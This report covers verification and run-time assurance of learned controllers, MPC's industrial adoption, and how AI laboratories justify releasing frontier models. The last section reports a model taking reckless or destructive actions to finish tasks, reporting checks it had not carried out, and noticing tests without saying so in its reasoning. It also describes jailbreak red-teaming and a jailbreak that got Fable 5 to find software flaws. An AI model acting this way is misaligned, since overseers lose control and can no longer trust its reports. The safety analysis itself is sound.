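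Closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified open-source designs inspired by ACAS X. Some later results are weaker. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) shows that the chance of a near collision is at most about 6 per cent in one set of encounters, in which the aircraft was already descending at almost 100 feet per second. That limit holds only if the model of the aircraft's motion is right.

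If a closed-loop proof fails, retraining may fix one failure and create another. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead search backwards for an earlier action that would have avoided the danger and change the controller only there. They repaired controllers for three simulated tasks this way. Their method needs a controller that divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and takes one action in each, so it doesn't apply directly to an ordinary network.

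### Were the networks worth the trouble?

ACAS Xu's networks copy a lookup table, so engineers can compare the two directly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table. They agreed with it on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where no turn was needed, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required one. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, because most states need no turn. Julian and colleagues had found much better agreement for their own network, so the result may not apply to every network of this kind.

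Boniol and colleagues also found that four of the ten Reluplex properties fail on at least one of the original tables. This contradicts the earlier proofs less than it seems to. Katz and colleagues had tested two of the four on only one network each, and a third had already failed on 35 networks. The fourth concerns a score, whereas the new method keeps only the final advice, so the two groups can't have tested exactly the same property. But when a table violates a property, a solver cannot determine which of them correctly describes what the aircraft should do.

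The new method stores each table as a binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions that shares repeated parts. This shrinks each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advice. Together they need about 12 MB, a tenth of Julian and colleagues' target. The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders. But for a single intruder, engineers could have solved the memory problem without a neural network, which supports the view that learning often adds too little.

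Engineers can also keep the network and store the exact table entries for the regions where it is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues call this a Safety Net and put its size at 65 MB or more, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks that replace one table.

### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance uses a similar fallback for controllers that have no complete table to copy. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple, verified backup and a rule for switching between them. The backup may be slow or inefficient as long as it keeps the plant safe. Sha's example of the general idea was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

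Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe. The system must switch to the backup before the plant leaves this region, which may be long before anything looks wrong. Kresse and colleagues point out that blocking only the last dangerous action can therefore come too late. NASA had a similar problem with the first safety monitor on the NF-15B.

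Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup simply brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 10 m before it starts to slow, so the switch must happen at least 50 m from the obstacle. A switch at 30 m would leave 20 m for braking, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. With a switch at 10 m, it would hit at full speed.

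The stopping distance also depends on the learned controller's last command. That command could keep the vehicle accelerating at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond, in which case the vehicle would reach 21.5 m/s and need almost 57 m in total to stop. The monitor also has to allow for the distance the vehicle travels between checks, which is about 2 m at ten checks a second.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

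Simplex replaces the learned controller completely when it switches. A safety filter changes each command only as much as necessary, often with the help of a control barrier function. This is a function h of the plant's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. As h approaches zero, the rule allows it to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

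For the vehicle, ignoring the half-second delay, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

If u is the commanded acceleration, h changes at the rate −v·(1 + u/a). The rule then becomes

u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
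| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts to brake gently well before the vehicle needs full braking. A larger α would let the learned controller drive normally for longer but require harder braking later. The rule never requires more than full braking, because h already includes the braking distance.

Schoellig and colleagues list barrier functions and safety filters among the ways to make model-based reinforcement learning safe. Finding a suitable barrier function h is much harder for a complicated plant, so researchers also train networks to represent h and check them with solvers, as they do with learned Lyapunov functions. The 2026 competition included 12 such checks, on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

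### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes how to use a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions to limit the behaviour of a "complex function", which can be a learned controller. Developers apply demanding assurance methods to these surrounding parts, so they don't have to show that the complex function is always right.

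This makes it more practical to get a learned controller approved, because engineers can write requirements for a monitor and test it like other software. An applicant who follows the standard still has to convince the authority that the monitor, the switch and the backup are adequate for the particular aircraft.

### Where the fallback can fail

Critics object that the backup and monitor need a trustworthy model of the plant. If the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s², switching at 50 m is too late, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Even on a dry road, a sensor that overstates the distance by 5 m delays the switch until 45 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A backup using the same faulty sensor won't detect the error.

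Supporters reply that these assumptions are easier to check than a network. The vehicle's monitor depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as the braking rate, the delay and the sensor error, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. This argument is good for a vehicle on a test track but weaker for plants whose worst-case behaviour is poorly known. Run-time assurance also still needs an error bound on the plant model.

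Engineers can allow for uncertainty by switching earlier, but this may erase the benefit of the learned controller. A monitor that always assumes a wet road must act at 90 m, even on dry roads where 50 m is enough. The monitor could estimate the road's grip and adjust the distance, but then safety depends on the estimate. Performance suffers less when a filter intervenes gradually. Designers can also train the controller with the filter in place, so that the controller learns to avoid interventions.

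Late switching can work when engineers know the plant well. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have used an automatic system that takes over from the pilot shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground. Its designers had it wait as long as possible, because pilots would have turned off a system that interrupted normal flying. It guards against a human pilot's mistakes, but a similar system could guard against a learned controller's mistakes.

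Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup, and some plants have none. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. NASA wanted the NF-15B's networks to help with damage that conventional controllers might not handle. If a conventional backup can fly the damaged aircraft, there is less need for the networks, and if it can't, switching to it won't save the aircraft. Run-time assurance is therefore better suited to learned controllers that save fuel or improve performance in ordinary conditions than to controllers meant for emergencies.

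## Industry surveys and plant records: which controllers were adopted

Refineries and chemical plants use controllers mainly to save energy and raise output in ordinary conditions. An owner can usually install a new controller without the kind of approval an aircraft needs. If certification were the main obstacle to adopting learned controllers, they should be common in these plants.

### The IFAC survey

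In March 2018 the industry committee of IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control, asked its members how much impact various control technologies had had in practice. Most members worked in industry or had spent most of their careers there. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, report that 66 of the 77 members answered. These are some of the results, which IFAC published in 2019:

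| Technology | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| System identification | 65% | 5% | 72% |
| Model predictive control (MPC) | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

A PID controller reacts to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. System identification means fitting models to measurements from a plant. Robust control uses a fixed controller designed to tolerate a stated amount of model error. "Intelligent control" is a loose label that usually covers neural networks and fuzzy logic.

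Members rated fitting a model to data far above letting a controller adjust itself. They expected intelligent control to advance more than anything else in the survey, but the time frame is unclear. IFAC gives it as five years, while Samad and colleagues give five in one place and ten in another.

The answers are members' opinions, not counts of installed controllers. Committees and national bodies within IFAC nominated many of the members, so the sample favours people who already follow control research. The results for robust control and adaptive control differ by only about five answers. Members also seem to have known little about other industries. Thousands of MPC systems were running by then, yet more than a third of the members did not rate MPC's impact as high. Companies keep some applications confidential, which makes such gaps more likely.

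About three of the 34 members with a background in the process industries rated the impact of adaptive control as high, compared with four of the 14 from aerospace. The certification explanation predicts a lower share in aerospace. But even if both groups held the same view, a gap this large in favour of aerospace would appear by chance about one time in ten. The aerospace members may also have been thinking of uncrewed uses such as the JDAM bomb.

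### Refineries used MPC before the proof existed

Control engineers don't always demand a proof before they adopt a controller, and the highly rated MPC is an example. According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, companies were using MPC successfully almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for MPC with limits on its inputs and outputs. Nikolaou thinks the 1973 energy crisis was a major reason companies adopted MPC, because the crisis forced refineries to run closer to their limits.

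*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces model predictive control to two industrial groups. Engineers at Shell Oil first used their version in 1973, and Cutler and Ramaker presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control. Richalet and colleagues independently described a similar method in 1976, which they called "heuristic". They had applied it to a refinery distillation column, a power-plant steam generator and a PVC plant.

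These early systems used learned models, since engineers fitted them to plant data. A typical model predicts the output y from the last N values of the input u:

y(k) = h₁·u(k−1) + h₂·u(k−2) + … + h_N·u(k−N)

The model usually has between 30 and 120 coefficients for each input-output pair. Their running sum gives the curve that the output follows after a step in the input. An operator who knows the plant can see whether this curve makes sense, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

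To get the data, engineers move each input up and down 8 to 15 times while the plant runs. The test can run around the clock for 5 to 15 days, with engineers watching. These moves provide the excitation that an adaptive controller lacks when the plant is running steadily. Afterwards, engineers normally freeze the model so it can't drift.

### How MPC can fail with a perfect model

Academic critics objected that the industrial algorithms did not guarantee stability even if the model was exact. The problem comes from planning only a limited distance ahead. Some plants first respond in the wrong direction, as the water level in a boiler can. A simple example is

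y(k+1) = −u(k) + 2·u(k−1)

Raising the input by 1 lowers the output by 1 at the next step, and then raises it to 1 above where it started. Suppose the controller knows this equation exactly and looks one step ahead. To put the next output on a target r, it chooses

u(k) = 2·u(k−1) − r

If the target is 1 and the input starts at 0, the next four inputs are −1, −3, −7 and −15. The output is exactly on target at every step, but the input keeps growing in magnitude until the valve reaches its limit.

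Now let the controller look P steps ahead, assume a constant input over that time, and minimise the sum of the squared errors. The predicted output is −u + 2·u(k−1) at the next step and u at all the later ones. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

u(k) − r = (2/P) · (u(k−1) − r)

With P = 1, the gap between the input and its correct value doubles at each step, as before. With P = 2 the gap never closes, and with P = 10 it shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. Practitioners generally set the horizon long enough to include the plant's full response, which avoids this failure without needing a theorem.

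Limits make the problem harder, because a controller whose valve is fully open has one fewer way to correct errors. With 20 limits, each either reached or not, there are about a million combinations. Engineers tested their designs in simulation but could not cover every combination.

Theorists began to supply the missing theory around 1990. In *Adaptive Optimal Control*, Bitmead, Gevers and Wertz (1990) set out to build a theory for generalized predictive control (GPC), an adaptive form of MPC that had already succeeded in industry. Their book includes an example in which GPC is unstable. In 1993 Rawlings and Muske published a stable version of MPC with an infinite horizon.

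In that proof, V is the cost of the best plan from the present state, counting all future errors. After one step, the controller can still follow the rest of the old plan, whose cost is V minus that of the step just taken. The new best plan cannot cost more than that, so V keeps falling and serves as a Lyapunov function. With a finite horizon the argument fails, because the new plan has to cover one extra step at the end, which may cost more than the one just completed. The basic proof also assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

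Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues reviewed the resulting theory in 2000. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of it and that practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem.

Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, an older method from the early 1960s, was guaranteed from the start to stabilise any reasonable linear plant if the model was perfect. It spread in aerospace but had little effect on the process industries, partly because it did not handle limits on valves and temperatures, and a plant earns the most money close to those limits. Qin and Badgwell think culture mattered even more. Plant engineers and technicians either had never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

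### Why plants accepted MPC

MPC usually sends targets to PID controllers, which move the valves. In a typical refinery, MPC runs about once a minute and the PID controllers run about once a second. If an operator switches MPC off, the PID controllers can hold the plant at the last targets it sent. This arrangement resembles the fallback designs of run-time assurance, although engineers developed it for practical reasons. MPC's slow pace also gives operators time to notice a bad decision.

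As a further safeguard, every product in Qin and Badgwell's survey let engineers set hard limits on each input and on how fast it could change. One product switched itself off if its plan ended too far from the intended operating point. Before letting a controller adjust the plant, engineers simulated it with deliberately wrong models. Then they ran it on the real plant without letting it act and compared its predictions with what happened.

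The benefit was also easy to see. Suppose a reactor must stay below 500 degrees and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. An operator who wants a margin of two standard deviations aims for 492. If better control halves the variation, the operator can aim for 496 with the same margin. The steadier temperature is profitable because it allows this higher target.

Richalet and colleagues reported gains of $150,000 a year from the refinery column and $220,000 from two columns at the PVC plant. In a 2011 review of the process industries, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues give one major vendor's figures for advanced control, including increases in output and reductions in fuel use of 3 to 5 per cent each. Such figures probably come mostly from successful projects, but the plant's owner can check them against the fuel bill.

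By mid-1999 vendors had reported more than 4,600 MPC applications to Qin and Badgwell, over twice as many as in their survey about five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 per cent of the applications whose industry was known. The largest controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Each vendor decided what counted as one application, so the totals are only a rough guide.

This history shows that control engineers sometimes use a method without a stability proof. It is weaker evidence about loops where the controller is the last protection. A refinery can explode, but it has separate shutdown systems and relief valves to prevent that if the MPC makes a mistake. Aircraft flight control usually has no comparable layer underneath that leaves time to recover from a mistake. Samad and colleagues say commercial aircraft still fly with gain-scheduled PID loops, partly because of the time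 and effort certification takes.

### Neural networks inside MPC

Some vendors put neural networks into MPC in the 1990s. By mid-1999 Pavilion Technologies reported 43 applications of its Process Perfecter and Aspen Technology reported 6 of Aspen Target. These 49 applications made up about 1 per cent of the MPC applications in the survey. The nonlinear MPC products as a group, including some without neural networks, were used mostly in chemicals, polymers, and air and gas processing.

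The vendors knew that these networks could be unreliable outside their training data. In a common type of network, the predicted effect of an input falls towards zero outside that data. A controller relying on that prediction would open a valve much too far, just as the cruise controller overcorrected when its model understated the throttle's effect.

Process Perfecter used a network only to model the plant's steady state, which the network learned from historical records. A simple linear model from plant tests described how the plant moved between steady states. Engineers could set upper and lower limits on the effect that the network assigned to each input. Aspen Target calculated a confidence index while it ran. When the index fell, Aspen Target gradually turned its own network off and relied on a linear model.

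These products show that engineers would put a neural network in a working plant if its authority was limited, but that it rarely seemed worth the trouble, even where no aviation regulator could block it. A nonlinear model needs more test data than a linear one and makes the optimisation harder to compute. According to Qin and Badgwell, practitioners were still asking when the extra expense could be justified.

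The steel industry also used neural networks to control the water cooling of hot steel. Craig and colleagues list this among the methods that some in the metals industry considered established.

Controllers that kept updating their models in service were less widely adopted. Qin and Badgwell knew of only two adaptive MPC products on the market, despite strong demand, and attributed this to how hard adaptive control is in practice. Self-tuning PID controllers, which have only a few numbers to adjust, had sold very well.

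### Data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

In 2018 Google announced that a system based on neural networks was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible settings would affect energy use, and chose the best ones within limits set by the operators. The local control system checked the commands again, and operators could return to the ordinary controls at any time. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. In 2022 they reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from trials of reinforcement learning at two other facilities. These are the companies' own figures, and a mistake in this task is more likely to damage servers than to hurt people.

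The best-known case in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Japan. The project began in 2020 as a government-subsidized demonstration, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, had developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, announced that the algorithm had run the column for 35 consecutive days (Yokogawa, 2022). It controlled valves that staff had operated by hand because, the companies said, existing control methods could not do the job.

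European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* reported in 2023 that the test had continued for almost a year. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system that year. Yokogawa said the system had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the baseline was the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the algorithm would save over a well-tuned automatic controller, or across the whole plant.

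A year of operation also doesn't establish a low rate of dangerous failures. Even with none in 8,760 hours, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below about one in 2,900 hours. Yokogawa now describes the system as routine. Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* presents it as a blueprint for others, but Yokogawa sponsored the article.

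Based on a search of public sources, Yokogawa called the 2023 adoption the first of its kind in the world, though the search could have missed unpublicised systems. If the claim is even roughly right, reinforcement learning had existed for decades before a chemical plant permanently adopted it for direct control.

### Adaptive controllers that won approval

A medical device is stronger evidence that a controller that adjusts itself can be certified. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in September 2016 for people with diabetes aged 14 and over. It measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically, and a large overdose can kill. Samad and colleagues report that it adapts its gains, its limits on insulin delivery and its internal models to each patient, and that more than 200,000 patients use it.

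The design keeps the adaptation within a familiar structure, built around a PID algorithm with a model of how insulin acts in the body. Patients still have to enter an estimate of the carbohydrates in each meal. The benefit is also large, since patients would otherwise have to adjust their insulin themselves many times a day. Few aircraft or chemical plants have such a poor method of control to replace.

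Since 2015 the Airbus A350 has carried software that estimates physical properties of its actuators in flight to detect faults earlier. The software had to pass extensive verification before certification. It monitors the actuators but does not control the aircraft, so it avoids the hardest problem with adaptive flight control.

### Why learned controllers are still rare in plants

Reinforcement learning still rarely reaches production in safety-critical processes, according to Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) in *DEPLOY-RL*. They state this as background and did not count installations. But the survey by Schoellig and colleagues is consistent with their claim, since the applications it covers are mostly in robotics and it mentions process control only briefly.

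Jang and colleagues blame the lack of a principled way to decide whether a trained controller is safe to use. Their method searches for conditions in which the controller fails, then estimates an upper limit on its failure rate across a stated set of operating conditions. It approves the controller only if that limit is at most 5 per cent. In doubtful cases the plant keeps using PID or MPC. In simulations of a paper mill and a standard chemical-process benchmark, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative method. Those rates may be low enough to help choose among controllers that have a good fallback, but are far too high for one that has to be safe on its own.

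A lack of acceptance criteria can't be the whole explanation, because plants adopted MPC without any. Samad and colleagues put more weight on economics. A new controller has to compete with an existing one that engineers have often tuned for years, and a company will pursue the new one only if it pays. In a separate survey of what industry wanted from its next products, cost reduction was among the top three aims in seven of eight sectors. It came first in aerospace, energy and the process industries, although only five people answered for aerospace.

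If a plant spends $10 million a year on fuel after installing MPC, a learned controller that saves another 1 per cent is worth $100,000 a year. That might not cover the salary of one specialist to maintain it, let alone new sensors and testing. The same 1 per cent would be worth much more to a company that could copy the controller to a hundred identical sites. But process plants differ, so engineers usually have to build and test each controller separately.

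Models fitted to data are particularly hard to maintain because plants change as catalysts age and equipment wears. In 2003, Qin and Badgwell found no good method for telling whether a model had deteriorated since its installation. They also reported that practitioners wanted help finding the cause when a controller performed badly. With a linear model, an engineer can compare each predicted response with the plant's actual response, but a neural network provides much less information for diagnosing the problem.

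Staff skills also affect which controllers plants adopt. Craig and colleagues say the number of control loops per engineer has risen rapidly, and they worry that falling research funding in the United States will leave fewer people in industry who know what advanced control can do. PID controllers suit plants with few control engineers because they generally need no model and are fairly easy to tune. MPC spread despite the shortage partly because vendors supplied the expertise. For example, an ethylene plant with Honeywell's MPC system needs either half of one engineer's time or a quarterly visit from Honeywell.

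The early history of MPC also fits the prediction that large companies with specialist staff would adopt new methods first. Shell developed its own version years before most plants could buy one. Yokogawa's project likewise needed a vendor's research staff, a university and public money to control a single column.

Regulation has slowed adoption in some process industries. Craig and colleagues say drug companies long had to seek recertification if they changed how they controlled an approved production process, which effectively kept the old controls in place. After an FDA initiative removed this obstacle, feedback control spread considerably in the industry, though from a low level and mostly in standard forms.

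## How AI laboratories justify releasing frontier models

An AI laboratory, like the owner of a refinery, usually decides for itself whether a new system is safe enough to use. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to obtain a certificate before releasing a frontier model. The leading developers instead follow their own safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

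Developers also publish a system card with each major model. This report describes how they tested the model and can run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report covering all its models every three to six months. The first, published in February 2026, addressed only a small number of catastrophic risks.

### The argument for release

The argument usually has four steps:

1. The developer tests whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon. If it doesn't, nobody can misuse it for that purpose.
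2. If the model has the capability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer argues that safeguards keep users from reaching it.
3. Those safeguards may not help if the model itself acts against its instructions, so the developer also tests for deception, sabotage and other misaligned behaviour.
4. The developer relies on monitoring to catch what the tests missed, and gives the riskiest version only to customers it has vetted.

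The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is similar. It calls the thresholds critical capability levels, and a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before external launch.

A laboratory can shorten its safety argument by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than one it had already assessed and released. Such a comparison is better evidence about capability than about behaviour, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Claude Sonnet 5 is well short of Anthropic's most capable model, and its *System Card* (2026) rates its alignment risk as "very low" but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

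One flaw can weaken several of the four steps, even though they look like independent layers of protection. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, both the capability and alignment results may be misleading.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's releases between April and June 2026 show how the argument works. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company saw signs of unusually strong capabilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before making an early version widely available to its staff, on 24 February. Tests then showed a large jump in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners, who would use it to defend software.

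Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the framework did not require this restriction. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Commenters in a forum discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, disagreed about whether this meant the policy had failed to control the release. Anthropic did act cautiously, but on its managers' judgement about a danger that its published thresholds did not cover.

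On 9 June the company released a stronger model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with some safeguards removed, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went on general sale with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives these findings:

| Threshold | Finding for Mythos 5 | Catastrophic risk, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as crossed | Low but not negligible |
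| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Not crossed, but a much less clear judgement than before | Low, but higher than for any previous model |
| Could do lasting damage through sabotage if misaligned | Applies | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Not crossed | – |

The strongest evidence on new weapons came from a harmless substitute task. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

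Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams is a small sample. Even if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places only one time in five. The 72.5-day figure is also an estimate.

The threshold's wording also mattered, and Anthropic had changed it on 26 May, two weeks before the release. Under the April wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, it had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for weapons at least comparable to COVID-19. The change reduced the damage required but increased the help required. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances,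 which sounds close to the significant help described in April. Anthropic said the new wording tracked the threat better, and it added safeguards even though it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. Still, a company that can rewrite the requirement shortly before the test has much more freedom than an aircraft manufacturer.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It also judged that Mythos 5 was far from able to replace its senior researchers, and gave examples of the model reporting checks it had not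 carried out. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

### How strong were the safeguards?

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests and passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. They covered cyberattacks and most questions about biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company kept data from all use of these models for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

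Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. If each hour had been an independent trial, the rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 333 hours. At a rate just under that limit, a hundred attackers working 40 hours each would find about a dozen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent all of them, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can react before anyone uses them widely.

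The classifiers also don't protect against someone stealing the model. Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards this way.

In alignment tests, Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and measurements of its internal activity indicated that it represented those actions as transgressions. It also often recognised that it was being tested, and did not always reveal this in its written reasoning. Anthropic measured the effect and tried suppressing it, but good test results are still less trustworthy because of it.

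Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. It still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Who decides and who reviews

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any release plans that depend on it. Between reports, the officer decides how a new model changes the previous assessment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, receive the reports after approval. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted reports.

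Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Because Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, this rule did not apply. The Trust can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. About once a year, outside reviewers separately check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

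Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At both companies, outside testers contribute evidence, but the developer sets the thresholds and weighs the results.

### Competitors and benefits

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

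Critics saw this as a broken commitment. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when a promise to pause was most useful because nobody had to act on it yet.

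Some promises to delay remain. They concern models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

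Both depend on knowing what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

The policy allows a marginal-risk argument that releasing a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. A related clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's.

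Risk Reports also have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic could cite software defence and drug research. In one study, the model designed proteins to bind to 14 targets and produced strong drug candidates for nine of them. But the people who gain from a new drug or cheaper programming are not necessarily those who would suffer from an attack, and the company that weighs the benefits against the risks earns money from the release.

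### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

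Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

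*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Without such a scale in June, a company and a government could disagree about whether the same jailbreak was a minor defect or grounds for withdrawing the product.

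### OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, although it had found that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI could not argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, it had to justify the release on the basis of safeguards and alignment.

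In tests with attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still get at least one answer about 59 per cent of the time. The refusal rate understates the overall protection, because real attackers also face classifiers, account checks and stricter limits if they look suspicious.

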